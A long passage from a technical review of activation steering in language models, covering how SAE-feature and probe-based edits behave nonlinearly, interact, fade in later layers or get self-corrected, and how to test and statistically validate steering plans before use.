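A token's probability rises while its M is above the current probability-weighted average. Steering raises that average, so most tokens' probabilities rise, peak and then fall, and only those of the tokens with the highest M keep rising. The table shows an invented example in which tokens A and B express the target concept and C does not.

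| Strength t | A (M = 2) | B (M = 1) | C (M = 0) | Concept (A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

B's probability peaks at a strength of about 2.2, but the probability of the whole concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's probability always rises this way in their model. A logistic surrogate also produces an S-shaped curve, so finding one in an experiment does not confirm the surrogate's slope. Here the concept's log-odds start with a slope of 1.1, and extrapolating from that slope gives a strength of 4.0 for a probability of 0.9. The actual probability at that strength is 0.975, because the slope increases as A replaces B. The log-odds between two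 single tokens, such as A and C, change linearly with strength in this theory. A score based on two fixed answers may therefore suit a linear plan better than a score for a broad concept.

Under the theory, a small edit of size t also increases cross-entropy, the average error in predicting text, in proportion to t². There is no linear term because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. Doubling a small edit therefore quadruples this damage while roughly doubling the benefit.

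Real transformers normalise the residual stream, so a very large edit outweighs everything else in it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the edit grows, steering every position makes the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector. The concept's probability therefore levels off, possibly well below 1. A large enough edit can always raise the probe's probability to RAPTOR's target of 0.9999, but the concept's probability in the model's output may never get that high.

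Tests on eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as joy and evil, mostly agreed with the theory. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero steering strength and then levelled off, and a judge model's ratings of concept presence usually followed an S-shaped curve. In some exceptions, strong steering made punctuation the most likely next token and the text degenerated. The theory and tests cover only mean-difference vectors, so SAE features and probe weights may give different curves. The researchers also acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume each context has a single concept.

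The steering strength needed for a given effect also varies between SAE features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that the closeness of a feature's decoder direction to its neighbours partly predicts this strength, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In deep layers, the required strength exceeded the largest they tested.

### Interactions between edits

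With two features, the second-order expansion gains a cross term:

F(h + t_1·d_1 + t_2·d_2) ≈ F(h) + s_1·t_1 + s_2·t_2 + ½·k_11·t_1² + ½·k_22·t_2² + k_12·t_1·t_2

The coefficient k_12 measures how much one edit changes the slope of the other. For edits of any size, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. Suppose the log-odds start at −1, and x_1 and x_2 are the amounts added to each feature. In all three cases below, one unit of either edit adds 1 to the log-odds.

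| Gain in log-odds | Gain from both edits | Interaction | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| x_1 + x_2, but never more than 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| x_1 + x_2 + x_1·x_2 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |

The second case could arise if each feature alone can fully activate the same later component. The third could arise if a later component responds most when both features are present. Second derivatives at the starting point would show the interaction in the third case but not in the second, where the response is linear until the component is fully active.

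Small interactions can add up, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of features. Suppose a plan edits 16 features and each edit alone adds 0.25, for a predicted gain of 4. If each of the 120 pairs interacts by −0.02, the total loss is 2.4 and the actual gain is 1.6.

Interactions also determine whether spreading an edit over several features reduces the harm from curvature. In the earlier example, 4 units of one feature gained 1.2 instead of 2. Splitting them equally between two such features gains 1.6 if the features do not interact. If k_12 is also −0.1, splitting gains only 1.2, the same as editing one feature.

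In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well the effects of features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features, removed random subsets of them and recorded the output for 384 subsets. They used 256 of the subsets to fit a model in which each feature has one fixed effect, and tested it on the other 128. Their additivity residual is the share of the variation in output that the model does not explain.

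The typical residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but it was often small. In the main comparison of three models and six behaviours, ranking the subsets by their summed effects gave almost the correct order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair raised the correlation to 0.996. SAE features had smaller residuals than random rotations of the same 16 directions. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.02 for the features and 0.12 for the rotations. This difference supports planning with SAE features rather than arbitrary directions, at least for ablation.

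However, interactions can be large even when the residual is small. If an experimenter applies each edit in the table independently with probability one half, the best additive model leaves 33 per cent of the variation unexplained in the second case but only 5 per cent in the third. The interaction is the same size in both cases, but the total variation is much larger in the third.

Steering effects combined much less predictably. Ma and colleagues applied 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features to Llama-3.1-8B and measured its overall response to 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The additive model left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained. Adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39 per cent and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Some of the remaining 39 per cent is probably estimation error, since the pairwise model has 137 coefficients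 fitted to 512 combinations. The additive model has only 17, so its poor fit is mostly because the effects do not add. The additive model's effects were estimated from the edited runs themselves, so a planner with ideal fixed weights would have done little better.

The ablation and steering experiments used different features and outputs, so their results may differ for several reasons. Edit size is probably one. When the researchers removed only half of each feature's contribution in the ablation experiment, the residual fell and the ranking improved in eight of nine settings. The residual was also lower at the latest layer than at the earliest in eight of nine comparisons, partly because fewer layers remained to combine the edits. Late edits may therefore add up better, but Khan and colleagues' results suggest they also need to be stronger.

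Adding features to an edit can reduce its effect. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that some single features corrected more unfaithful answers than all the selected features together, and attributes this to redundancy and neglected interactions. The combined edit could also have been too strong. Similarly, in Tiwari and colleagues' joint ablation, removing more shared features changed fewer answers.

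### Later layers

An edit can change a probe's score at the edited layer without changing the model's output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They fitted linear probes with a ridge penalty to predict these ratings from activations. At layer 9, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering with the probe's weights at a single layer did not change the ratings.

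The researchers applied their probes at a series of later layers and found that the effect was visible at the edited layer but disappeared within a few layers. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, it lasted until the output. A mean-difference vector worked at a single layer, but its largest effect on the target emotion was smaller than that of the probe weights applied across several layers.

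Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected the intervention. This is plausible, but the probes at later layers may instead have failed to detect a vector that was still present. Adding a probe's own weight vector always raises that probe's score, so the effect at the edited layer was certain in advance. The later probes have different weights, and if these are nearly at right angles to the added vector, their scores will barely change even if the vector remains in the residual stream. Measuring how much of the original vector remained at each layer would distinguish the two explanations. The comparison with steering at eight layers also changes the total amount added, so it does not isolate the benefit of spreading the edit across layers.

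A sensitivity measured at the model's output already includes any weakening of small edits by later layers, but it doesn't show whether those layers correct large edits more strongly.

### Models that correct themselves

A model can also undo an edit's effect as it generates later tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them with unrelated SAE features. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

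The researchers set each feature's strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its steered responses, and in 3.8 per cent of all responses its final attempt was better than its first. The other models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, did this less than 1 per cent of the time. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. In Llama-3.3-70B, successful corrections were most common slightly below the chosen strength. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text incoherent.

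Much of this behaviour is a response to the text already written. When given the start of an off-topic response, the unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The model can therefore restart without detecting altered activations.

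What happens after the restart is harder to explain. Another test scored the relevance of text that the model wrote under steering. The average score was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 54.5 after a natural self-correction. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model. Zero-ablating 26 SAE features associated with self-correction reduced the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, while ablating random features did not reduce successful corrections.

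A sensitivity for the next token describes only one step, which limits its use for planning. In a long response, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a correct first-token prediction may not hold for the whole text. Explicit restarts are too rare to have much effect on most averages, but the measure doesn't count silent recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues used edits that were deliberately irrelevant to the question, and they did not test probe-based steering. A planned edit that fits the prompt may give the model less to correct.

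### Lagged Coupling

Sensitivities can also change during training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight training snapshots from steps 1,000 to 143,000. "Readable before causal" here means earlier in training, not in an earlier layer.

For each of four kinds of task, Xun measured three things:

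- how well a logistic probe could read the target variable from the activations
- how well the model's own answer scores separated the right answers from the wrong ones
- how much adding the probe's direction, scaled to length one, changed the margin between the right answer's logit and the highest other logit.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onwards in every model. The models' answers improved much later, and in the 12-billion-parameter model their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. Steering hardly worked. Xun compared each steering effect with the effects of random directions of the same length at the same place in the model. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, the steering effect was within two standard deviations of the random average.

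Larger edits did not help in the combinations without an effect, where the dose-response curves were flat at every strength tested. If the edit had only been too weak, the effect should have grown with strength. The random directions of equal length show how much the output changes when an experimenter adds any vector of that size. Together, the two controls suggest that the problem was the edit's direction rather than its strength.

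Four of the five exceptions were negative and occurred in the first 2,000 steps, where steering towards the answer lowered its margin. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions among 48 combinations, so five is only modestly more than expected. But it would be unusual for four of them to fall among the 12 earliest combinations and all have the same sign. The only positive exception, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by the next snapshot.

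There was no clear causal effect even at the last snapshot, although the title suggests that one eventually follows. The evidence is stronger for persistent readability without control than for delayed control. It also comes from one kind of direction, a classifier's weights, which often steered worse than the mean difference in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The probes may also have relied on the wording of the prompts, since they were nearly perfect at step 1,000, when the models could barely answer.

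The experiment had limited precision in the larger models. In the largest, the typical random edit changed the margin by 0.033. If random effects are normally distributed, only an effect of about 0.1 or more would have stood out from them. That still rules out the strong effect that a large probe weight might suggest. A replication with two OLMo-2 models found a weaker version of the same pattern, and the tasks were narrow, so it is unclear how general the result is.

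### Variation between prompts

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how much steering varies between prompts. The team steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with mean-difference vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they used seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a line to how the desired answer's logit minus the other answer's logit changed with strength. The slope is the question's steerability.

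The slope varied widely between questions in every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, so steering made the desired answer less likely. A planner who adapts the steering strength to each prompt but uses the average slope would make the largest edits on the prompts furthest from the target. Among prompts with negative slopes, those edits would do the most harm.

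Part of the variation came from the question format. The vectors often worked better when the desired answer was "A" rather than "B", or the reverse, and when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these options when they built the vectors, so an uneven training set did not cause this. In many datasets, these factors left much of the variation unexplained. Changing the instructions also tended to weaken steering. The vectors transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a drawback when the aim is to produce unusual behaviour.

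Later research explains some of this variation. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so a strength that suits one prompt can be excessive for another. But the theory cannot explain the reversals, because it predicts that the target concept becomes more likely in every context. This may be because a vector built from real prompts also contains format information, such as the answer letter, which the theory leaves out. For ablations, variation between prompts can distort even the average effect, through the edit-gradient covariance that Guo and colleagues describe.

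### The intercept after an edit

An intercept fitted on unedited runs gives the right average starting point for those runs, but the same constant may not apply after an edit.

Take, for example, the response with a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of −0.1. Near t = 0, the gain follows a line with slope 0.5 and intercept 0. Near t = 4, the closest line has slope 0.1 and intercept 0.8. Extending the first line to t = 4 predicts a gain of 2, but the actual gain is 1.2. Correcting only the intercept would fix this prediction, but the slope would still be five times too large for the next small increase in t.

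An offset can also appear without curvature. The proof by Guo and colleagues uses two responses that agree on every unedited prompt. If a planner adds the same vector u to every prompt, the two responses differ by a constant, ζ·u, where ζ is the difference between their gradients. This difference looks exactly like an error in the intercept, and the planner cannot detect it by collecting more unedited runs.

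Good calibration before an edit doesn't guarantee accurate predictions after it. Bigelow and colleagues found that their probes' predictions were systematically biased even on ordinary stories. They corrected most of the bias with isotonic regression, which maps predicted ratings to real ones with a curve that never falls. They fitted this curve, like the probes, to unedited activations. Because the curve need not be straight, a probe weight no longer corresponds to a fixed change in the rating.

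Refitting on edited runs helps only if one linear function fits them all. Ma and colleagues prove that whenever the additivity residual is above zero, no single set of weights and intercept can match the output for every combination of edits. A refitted intercept may be accurate on average for the sampled edits but wrong for a new combination.

In a transformer that normalises its activations, steering every position strongly enough drives different prompts towards the same output, so the difference between their log-odds disappears. A linear surrogate wrongly predicts that two prompts with initial log-odds of −3 and 1 will stay 4 apart however large the edit.

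## How to test sensitivities before planning edits

A plan depends on predictions about how a model will behave after an edit, so testing them requires running the edited model. Because these runs take a lot of compute, a planner should first narrow the list of candidate features with tests that need less, and save edited runs for features that may enter the plan. Tiwari and colleagues followed a similar order, checking alignment with their probe first, then gradients, then ablations.

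### The tests in order

Suppose a planner has a probe on SAE features, a behaviour score and 200 prompts not used to fit the probe. The planner first uses the probe to list, say, 50 features. This list can omit important features, as Tiwari and colleagues' ranking did. The next step computes a gradient for every feature in the dictionary anyway, so the planner can use the gradients to add candidates the probe missed.

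The planner next computes each candidate's intervention attribution for the planned type of edit. This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting this estimate with a confidence interval from held-out prompts, along with the share of the edit that lies outside the span of the observed activations.

The third step edits the model. The planner steers each candidate up and down by a small amount ε and takes the central difference:

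measured slope = [F(h + ε·d_i) − F(h − ε·d_i)] / (2ε)

Suppose a feature has a slope of 0.8 and a curvature of −0.1, and ε is 0.5. Steering up changes the score by 0.3875 and steering down changes it by −0.4125. The central difference is exactly 0.8, while the upward run alone would give 0.775. Adding the two changes and dividing by ε² gives the curvature, −0.1, without any more runs.

Gradients predict the effects of such small steps almost perfectly, so comparing the two estimates mainly checks that the code edits the right layer and position, in the right units and direction. If the estimates disagree, the planner can halve ε. This shrinks an error from too large a step to about a quarter of its size, while an error from a bug usually remains.

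Next, the planner compares the measured slopes with the probe's weights. If many signs disagree, the planner cannot use the weights to decide which way to push. If the signs and ranks mostly agree, the probe is a reasonable way to find more candidates for the same task. To set doses from the weights, the planner also needs the ratio of slope to weight to be nearly the same for every candidate, so that one correction factor works for all of them. The same runs can also help the planner choose the ridge penalty, as Emneby and colleagues did.

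Even a correct slope is little help in predicting the effect of a large edit. The planner therefore repeats the test at the planned strength, with the planned type of edit and only in the planned direction, because averaging upward and downward effects can hide a difference between them. Finally, the planner tests the whole plan by editing all its features together at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the planned strength. If the joint effect at full strength differs from the sum of the separate effects, the edits interact.

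The table shows the number of model runs for 50 candidates, ten of which pass the small-step test. These numbers apply if the ten single-feature edits have the same length and can therefore share one set of random directions.

| Test | Forward runs | What the result can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist from stored activations | 0 | A list of candidates |
| Gradients | 200, plus 200 backward | A ranking and signs for small edits |
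| 50 features, small steps up and down | 20,000 | Confirmed signs and slopes for small edits |
| Ten features at the planned strength | 2,000 | A sign and a dose for each feature alone |
| Twenty random directions of the same length | 4,000 | A claim that the effect is specific to the feature |
| The whole plan at four strengths | 800 | A dose for this plan |
| Twenty random vectors as long as the plan | 4,000 | A claim that the plan's effect is specific |

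The total is 31,000 forward runs. Nearly two thirds are for small steps, where gradients are already reliable. If the planner checks only five candidates with small steps, the total falls to 13,000. Testing all 16,000 features of a typical dictionary with small steps would take 6.4 million runs. These figures are for a score that depends on the next token. For open-ended behaviour, each run has to generate a text, which takes much longer, and a judge has to score it.

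### The example plan, tested and revised

The invented example from earlier had weights of (1.5, 0.5) and a score of −1.1, and needed a gain of 3.30 to reach a probability of 0.9. Suppose that the central differences are (0.1, 0.8). Both signs are right, but the order is reversed, and the ratios of slope to weight are 0.07 and 1.6, so no single factor can correct the weights. The shortest edit, (1.98, 0.66), gains

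0.1·1.98 + 0.8·0.66 = 0.73

and reaches a probability of 0.41. The surrogate predicted 0.9 for all four plans, but the measured slopes separate them.

| Plan | Changes in features 1 and 2 | Probability from the measured slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total change | (2.20, 0) | 0.29 |
| Shortest edit | (1.98, 0.66) | 0.41 |
| Shortest with feature 1 at most 2.0 | (1.60, 1.79) | 0.62 |
| Shortest in standard deviations | (0.79, 4.22) | 0.91 |

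The last plan comes close to the target because the choice of units happened to put most of the change into the feature with the larger real slope.

Replacing the weights with the measured slopes gives a new shortest edit, (0.51, 4.06), which would raise feature 2 from 0.6 to 4.66. If that feature never exceeds 2 in the data, the small-step test doesn't measure the effect at such a level, and the planner has to reject the plan or test it at full strength. Keeping both features at or below 2 limits the gain to 0.1·1.6 + 0.8·1.4 = 1.28, for a probability of 0.54, so these two features cannot reach the target within the observed range.

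Suppose the planner tests the larger edit anyway and finds that feature 2 has a curvature of −0.1. The gain is then 2.47 instead of 3.30, and the probability is 0.80. Each further unit of feature 2 adds less than the one before, and the next would add under 0.4. The planner could accept 0.80 if the text remains coherent, or look for a third feature.

### Random directions and null results

Any large enough vector changes a model's output, so the planner needs to compare a feature's effect with those of random vectors of the same length. If the planner tests 20 random vectors, a feature whose vector is no different from a random one has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5 per cent, of having a larger effect than all of them. For ten features, the planner needs about 200 random vectors to keep the chance of any false positive at about 5 per cent.

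A random vector of equal length can be too easy a comparison, because it lies mostly in the low-capacity directions that Shafran and Geva identified, which barely affect the output. Decoder directions of randomly chosen features are a harder comparison. Another option is to match side effects instead of length, as Sadeghi and Becker did when they steered three models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions that the models got wrong and were uncertain about, steering with the mean difference raised the abstention rate by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions under the same limit on side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so their effect in Qwen was almost a third as large as the mean difference's.

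In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), comparing steering with random perturbations changed the conclusion. A linear probe detected hazards in a language model's activations with an AUROC of 0.982. Concept steering corrected some of the hazards that the model had missed but disrupted more than half of its correct detections, and random perturbations did about the same. Counting only the corrections would have suggested a partial success. Another vector, applied at ten times its standard strength, corrected 19 misses and disrupted 4 correct detections, which is a net gain, but it left 76 per cent of the misses uncorrected.

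The same paper identified 3,695 SAE features significantly related to hazards, and steering with them produced no corrections and no disruptions in any condition. This may mean that the features have no influence, but the result would be the same if the edit never reached the output or was far too weak. A positive control, meaning an edit already known to change this output through the same code, would distinguish these cases.

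Small effects need similar care, because a confidence interval that includes zero does not show that an effect is absent. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen size, in this case 3 percentage points of accuracy. The paper steered a medical question-answering model with six sets of probe directions, each for particular kinds of error. One set changed accuracy by −0.5 points (interval −3.1 to 2.0), and the test ruled out an effect larger than 3 points. Another changed it by +1.8 points (interval −0.8 to 4.4), so a useful improvement remained possible. Four of the six sets passed the test.

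### Measuring the output and its coherence

The outcome has to be measured from the model's output. RAPTOR's success rate doesn't meet this requirement because it comes from the probe's own score. An inaccurate measure of the output can also mislead. Khan and colleagues studied which SAE features are easy to steer, but they counted refusals with a keyword classifier that recognised only 57.5 per cent of them, so they probably overestimated the strength needed to produce a given increase in refusals.

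Strong edits can raise a behaviour score by ruining the text. Khan and colleagues discard an output if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or is very improbable under the unsteered model. This keeps gibberish from counting as a refusal. At one layer, the filter removed about 24 per cent of outputs. A planner should also report how much was removed, because otherwise a plan that works on three quarters of prompts and produces gibberish on the rest would look like a complete success.

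Another way is to limit how much each vector harms the model's predictions before measuring its benefit. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) choose each vector's strength so that the model's cross-entropy rises by 0.5, which lets them compare vectors at equal harm instead of equal length. This limit is generous because it multiplies the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by about 1.65.

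### Getting the direction right

The steering bug in the July 2026 audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, came from how the code matched SAE features with known ones. It used the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which is reasonable for recognising a concept because an exact opposite is just as good a match. But the steering code then ignored the sign, so it pushed opposite matches the wrong way. This drove the output below zero, and because the model's last step replaces negative numbers with zero, the measured effect was exactly zero.

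The audit's repaired code returns the similarity and its sign separately, and its steering function requires the caller to supply a sign. A permanent test uses a feature that points the wrong way and checks that the wrong sign has zero effect and the right sign has a positive effect. Ranking features by the size of c_i, the projected probe weight, can lead to the same mistake, because the absolute value discards the sign that the edit needs. In a language model, the wrong sign would usually reverse the effect instead of cancelling it, and that reversal is easy to mistake for a finding about the model.

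The audit also shows why the test should use the planned type of edit: a planner who relied on ablation would have discarded features that steer well. In the audit's small artificial model, some pairs of features point in opposite directions, and the SAE had one feature for each pair, which was active for one member and never for the other. Ablating that SAE feature therefore had no effect on the second member, but steering with the sign reversed did. Across five such pairs, this steering moved the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

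Before planning an ablation, researchers can easily check how often the feature is active on prompts where the concept is present. If it is never active, ablating it on those prompts cannot have any effect. The audit found that 77 per cent of features were inactive in a deliberately degraded SAE, but that figure includes many matches below the audit's own similarity threshold. In a rerun, 3 of the degraded SAE's 18 features above the threshold were inactive, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE. In a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, one of seven was inactive, but seven features are too few to estimate a rate.

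Clamping causes another sign problem, because setting a feature to a fixed value increases its activation on prompts where it was below that value and decreases it where it was above. To avoid this, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction instead.

### Statistics for tests chosen along the way

When a planner searches many candidate features, some will appear to have an effect by chance. If 50 features have no effect, the largest estimate will typically be more than two standard errors above zero. The planner should therefore measure the selected features again on fresh prompts before using their slopes in a plan. *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), another version of the study by McKenzie and colleagues, includes such a check. The team had chosen the self-correction features by contrasting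 two sets of texts, and ablating them on held-out prompts still reduced successful self-correction by 30 to 45 per cent.

Planners also tend to look at results as they arrive, stop when the evidence seems clear, and run more tests where they see failures. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives methods that remain valid under these habits. First the experimenter states what the claim is about: a distribution of prompts, a distribution of edits, and a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the steered answer is the desired one. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, an average is within a given margin of the truth with probability 1 − δ when

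n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2·margin²)

A margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence requires 738 prompts. With 200 prompts the margin is 0.096 for a single candidate, or 0.138 if it has to hold for 50 candidates at once. This formula allows for the most variable scores possible, so it overstates the margin for scores that vary less. Still, 200 prompts may be too few for a yes-or-no score, even if they are enough to estimate a slope in log-odds.

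The formula is not valid if you check the results after every hundred tests and stop when they look favourable. For that, Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true value. The simplest version divides the allowed error probability among all possible stopping times. After 1,000 tests, its margin at 95 per cent confidence is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a single planned analysis. A more elaborate version uses the observed variance, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

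Concentrating tests on likely failures makes the average failure rate describe the chosen tests instead of the intended edits. Suppose that a tenth of the intended edits are strong and fail half the time, while the rest are moderate and fail 2 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 6.8 per cent. A planner who draws half of the tests from the intended mix and makes the other half strong will see failures in 28 per cent of runs. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by its intended probability divided by the probability with which the planner drew it. A strong edit then has a weight of 0.18 and a moderate one a weight of 2, and the weighted average is again 6.8 per cent. Drawing some of the tests from the intended mix keeps the weights from becoming very large.

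These guarantees apply only to the claim stated at the start. If the planner changes the plan because of failures, the new plan is a new claim and needs its own tests. Asiaee's experiments were on simplified accounts of a digit classifier and a circuit in GPT-2 Small, so the practical savings for steering plans are unknown. Guo and colleagues suggest this approach for edits that a researcher chooses adaptively, but they did not use it themselves.

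### Calibrating a probe's dose and abstaining

A planner can keep the probe's formula for edit strength and test only the strengths it produces. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MERA, which fits linear probes to predict a model's error on a question, defined as 1 minus the probability of the right answer. If the predicted error w·h is above a threshold E*, MERA makes the shortest edit that lowers it to E*, which is g·w/(w·w) with g = E* − w·h. Otherwise it makes no edit. The gain g is therefore negative whenever MERA edits. A second version of the formula in the paper replaces negative strengths with zero. Taken literally, it would leave cases above E* unchanged and raise the predicted error of cases below it, so implementations should use the first version.

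The important step is the choice of E*. Hedström and colleagues try ten values on labelled questions that played no part in training the probe, and measure the model's real accuracy for each. They accept a value only if accuracy rises by more than

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of values and N the number of questions. With K = 10 and δ = 0.01, the required gain is 13.8 percentage points for 200 questions and 6.2 points for 1,000. If no value passes, the method abstains and leaves the model as it is. This margin is correct for a score between 0 and 1. On a single question, however, the change in accuracy can be −1, 0 or 1, and the same inequality would then require twice the margin, unless one treats the unsteered accuracy as known exactly.

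The tests of MERA covered six small models, five tasks and two ways of reading the model's answer. Across these 60 combinations, accuracy rose in 24, stayed the same in 34 and fell by about one per cent in 2. The gains were between 10 and 87 per cent of the possible improvement. Most came from simple tasks such as detecting spam, and only 3 of the 24 combinations with exam questions improved. Steering with logistic probe weights at a fixed strength was far more erratic, achieving up to 88 per cent of the possible improvement in some cases and reducing accuracy to zero in others. Several rows of results for the comparison methods are identical, probably because of copying errors, so the comparison is less certain than MERA's own results.

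MERA therefore supports an edit strength for one task and one kind of prompt, without requiring the probe's weights to be the right size. Calibration can compensate for weights that are somewhat too large or too small by choosing another threshold, but the threshold can't go below a predicted error of zero, which limits how strong the edit can be. If the real sensitivity is a thirtieth of what the weights imply, even the strongest available edit has only a thirtieth of the intended effect. The method will then abstain even though a stronger edit along the same direction might work, so abstention is evidence only against the strengths tested.

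Hedström and colleagues warn that the edits could harm abilities they did not test. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) adds that MERA does not directly address open-ended writing and that its evaluation does not measure whether text is plausible. The probes on Gemma's SAE features predicted errors no better than probes on raw activations, which removes one possible reason to use SAE features for this purpose.

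An even more modest approach is to use a probe only to decide when to steer, and to take the direction from elsewhere. Sadeghi and Becker tried this for questions that a model cannot answer, steering along the mean difference only where a probe predicted that the answer was unknown. They compared this with ungated steering, setting the strengths so that both caused equal unwanted abstention. Gated steering raised abstention on uncertain errors by 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, while ungated steering raised it by 25, 12 and 15 points. This method uses the probe for detection, which its training optimises, and does not treat its weights as sensitivities.

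### Surrogates fitted to interventions

If observational data are the problem, one can keep the linear surrogate and fit it to edited runs instead. Chalnev and colleagues do this in SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS). They steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 decoder directions from a large SAE, using their cross-entropy rule to set each strength. They then ran the generated texts back through the model and used a smaller SAE with 16,384 features to measure how much more active each feature was than on unsteered text. A linear map fitted to these results predicts the effects of any steering vector.

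To promote a feature, Chalnev and colleagues take the direction that the feature responds to most, according to the map, and subtract a component for changes that steering tends to cause in general. The resulting vector can differ a lot from the feature's decoder direction. For example, one feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with its decoder direction produces the digits of years. A map built from interventions can capture this effect, while a probe that detects months would not.

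A language model rated the texts for nine topics on the intended behaviour and on coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings. With each method at its best strength, SAE-TS scored highest on seven topics. For London it scored 0.58, while the decoder direction and the mean difference both scored below 0.01. The mean difference was slightly better for French, and the decoder direction was negligibly better for praise.

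These scores show that the map finds good directions, which most probes do not. They do not show that it predicts what strength to use, because the comparison tried many strengths and kept the best one, and the map describes edits only at the single level of damage used for the data. Collecting the data also takes a lot of computation. Chalnev and colleagues generated 896 short texts per vector to measure individual features, and at that rate 50,000 vectors would require about 45 million texts. That could make sense for a dictionary that many people will use for years. For one behaviour and 50 candidates, direct tests take far less computation.

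Causal mediation measures what each component contributes instead of inferring it from probe weights. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) apply it to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. They run a model on a prompt such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and replace one head's output with its output when the prompt asks for verse instead. The head's score is how much this replacement makes a whole response in verse more likely relative to one in prose. They then steer the heads with the highest scores. A gradient approximation estimates the scores for all heads using two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

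They compared this with choosing heads by the accuracy of a linear probe. In Qwen-14B, heads chosen by mediation steered better in six of the nine combinations of task and steering method, equally well in one and worse in two. For inducing refusals with mean-difference vectors, the success rates were 0.46 for mediation, 0.20 for the probes and 0.25 for random heads, so the probes did no better than random selection. But for verse, one steering method had a success rate of 0.45 with the probe's heads and 0.20 with mediation's. The gradient approximation was always within 0.06 of full mediation in this model.

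The success rates are averages over 12 fractions of heads and 10 steering strengths, including settings that steer every head, where the ranking makes no difference. They therefore measure how well a ranking works across settings, but they don't show which strength to use. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues searched for the strength separately. The method ranks heads, so its advantage over probes may not carry over to SAE features.

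Khan and colleagues' method takes the least compute of the replacements, because it needs no model runs once a planner has the SAE. It predicts the required steering strength from how close a feature's decoder direction is to neighbouring ones. They define the required strength as the smallest of eight tested values that raises the refusal rate by ten points. Features with closer neighbours needed less strength. The closeness score distinguished features that needed a strength of at most 3 from the rest with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82, depending on the model and layer.

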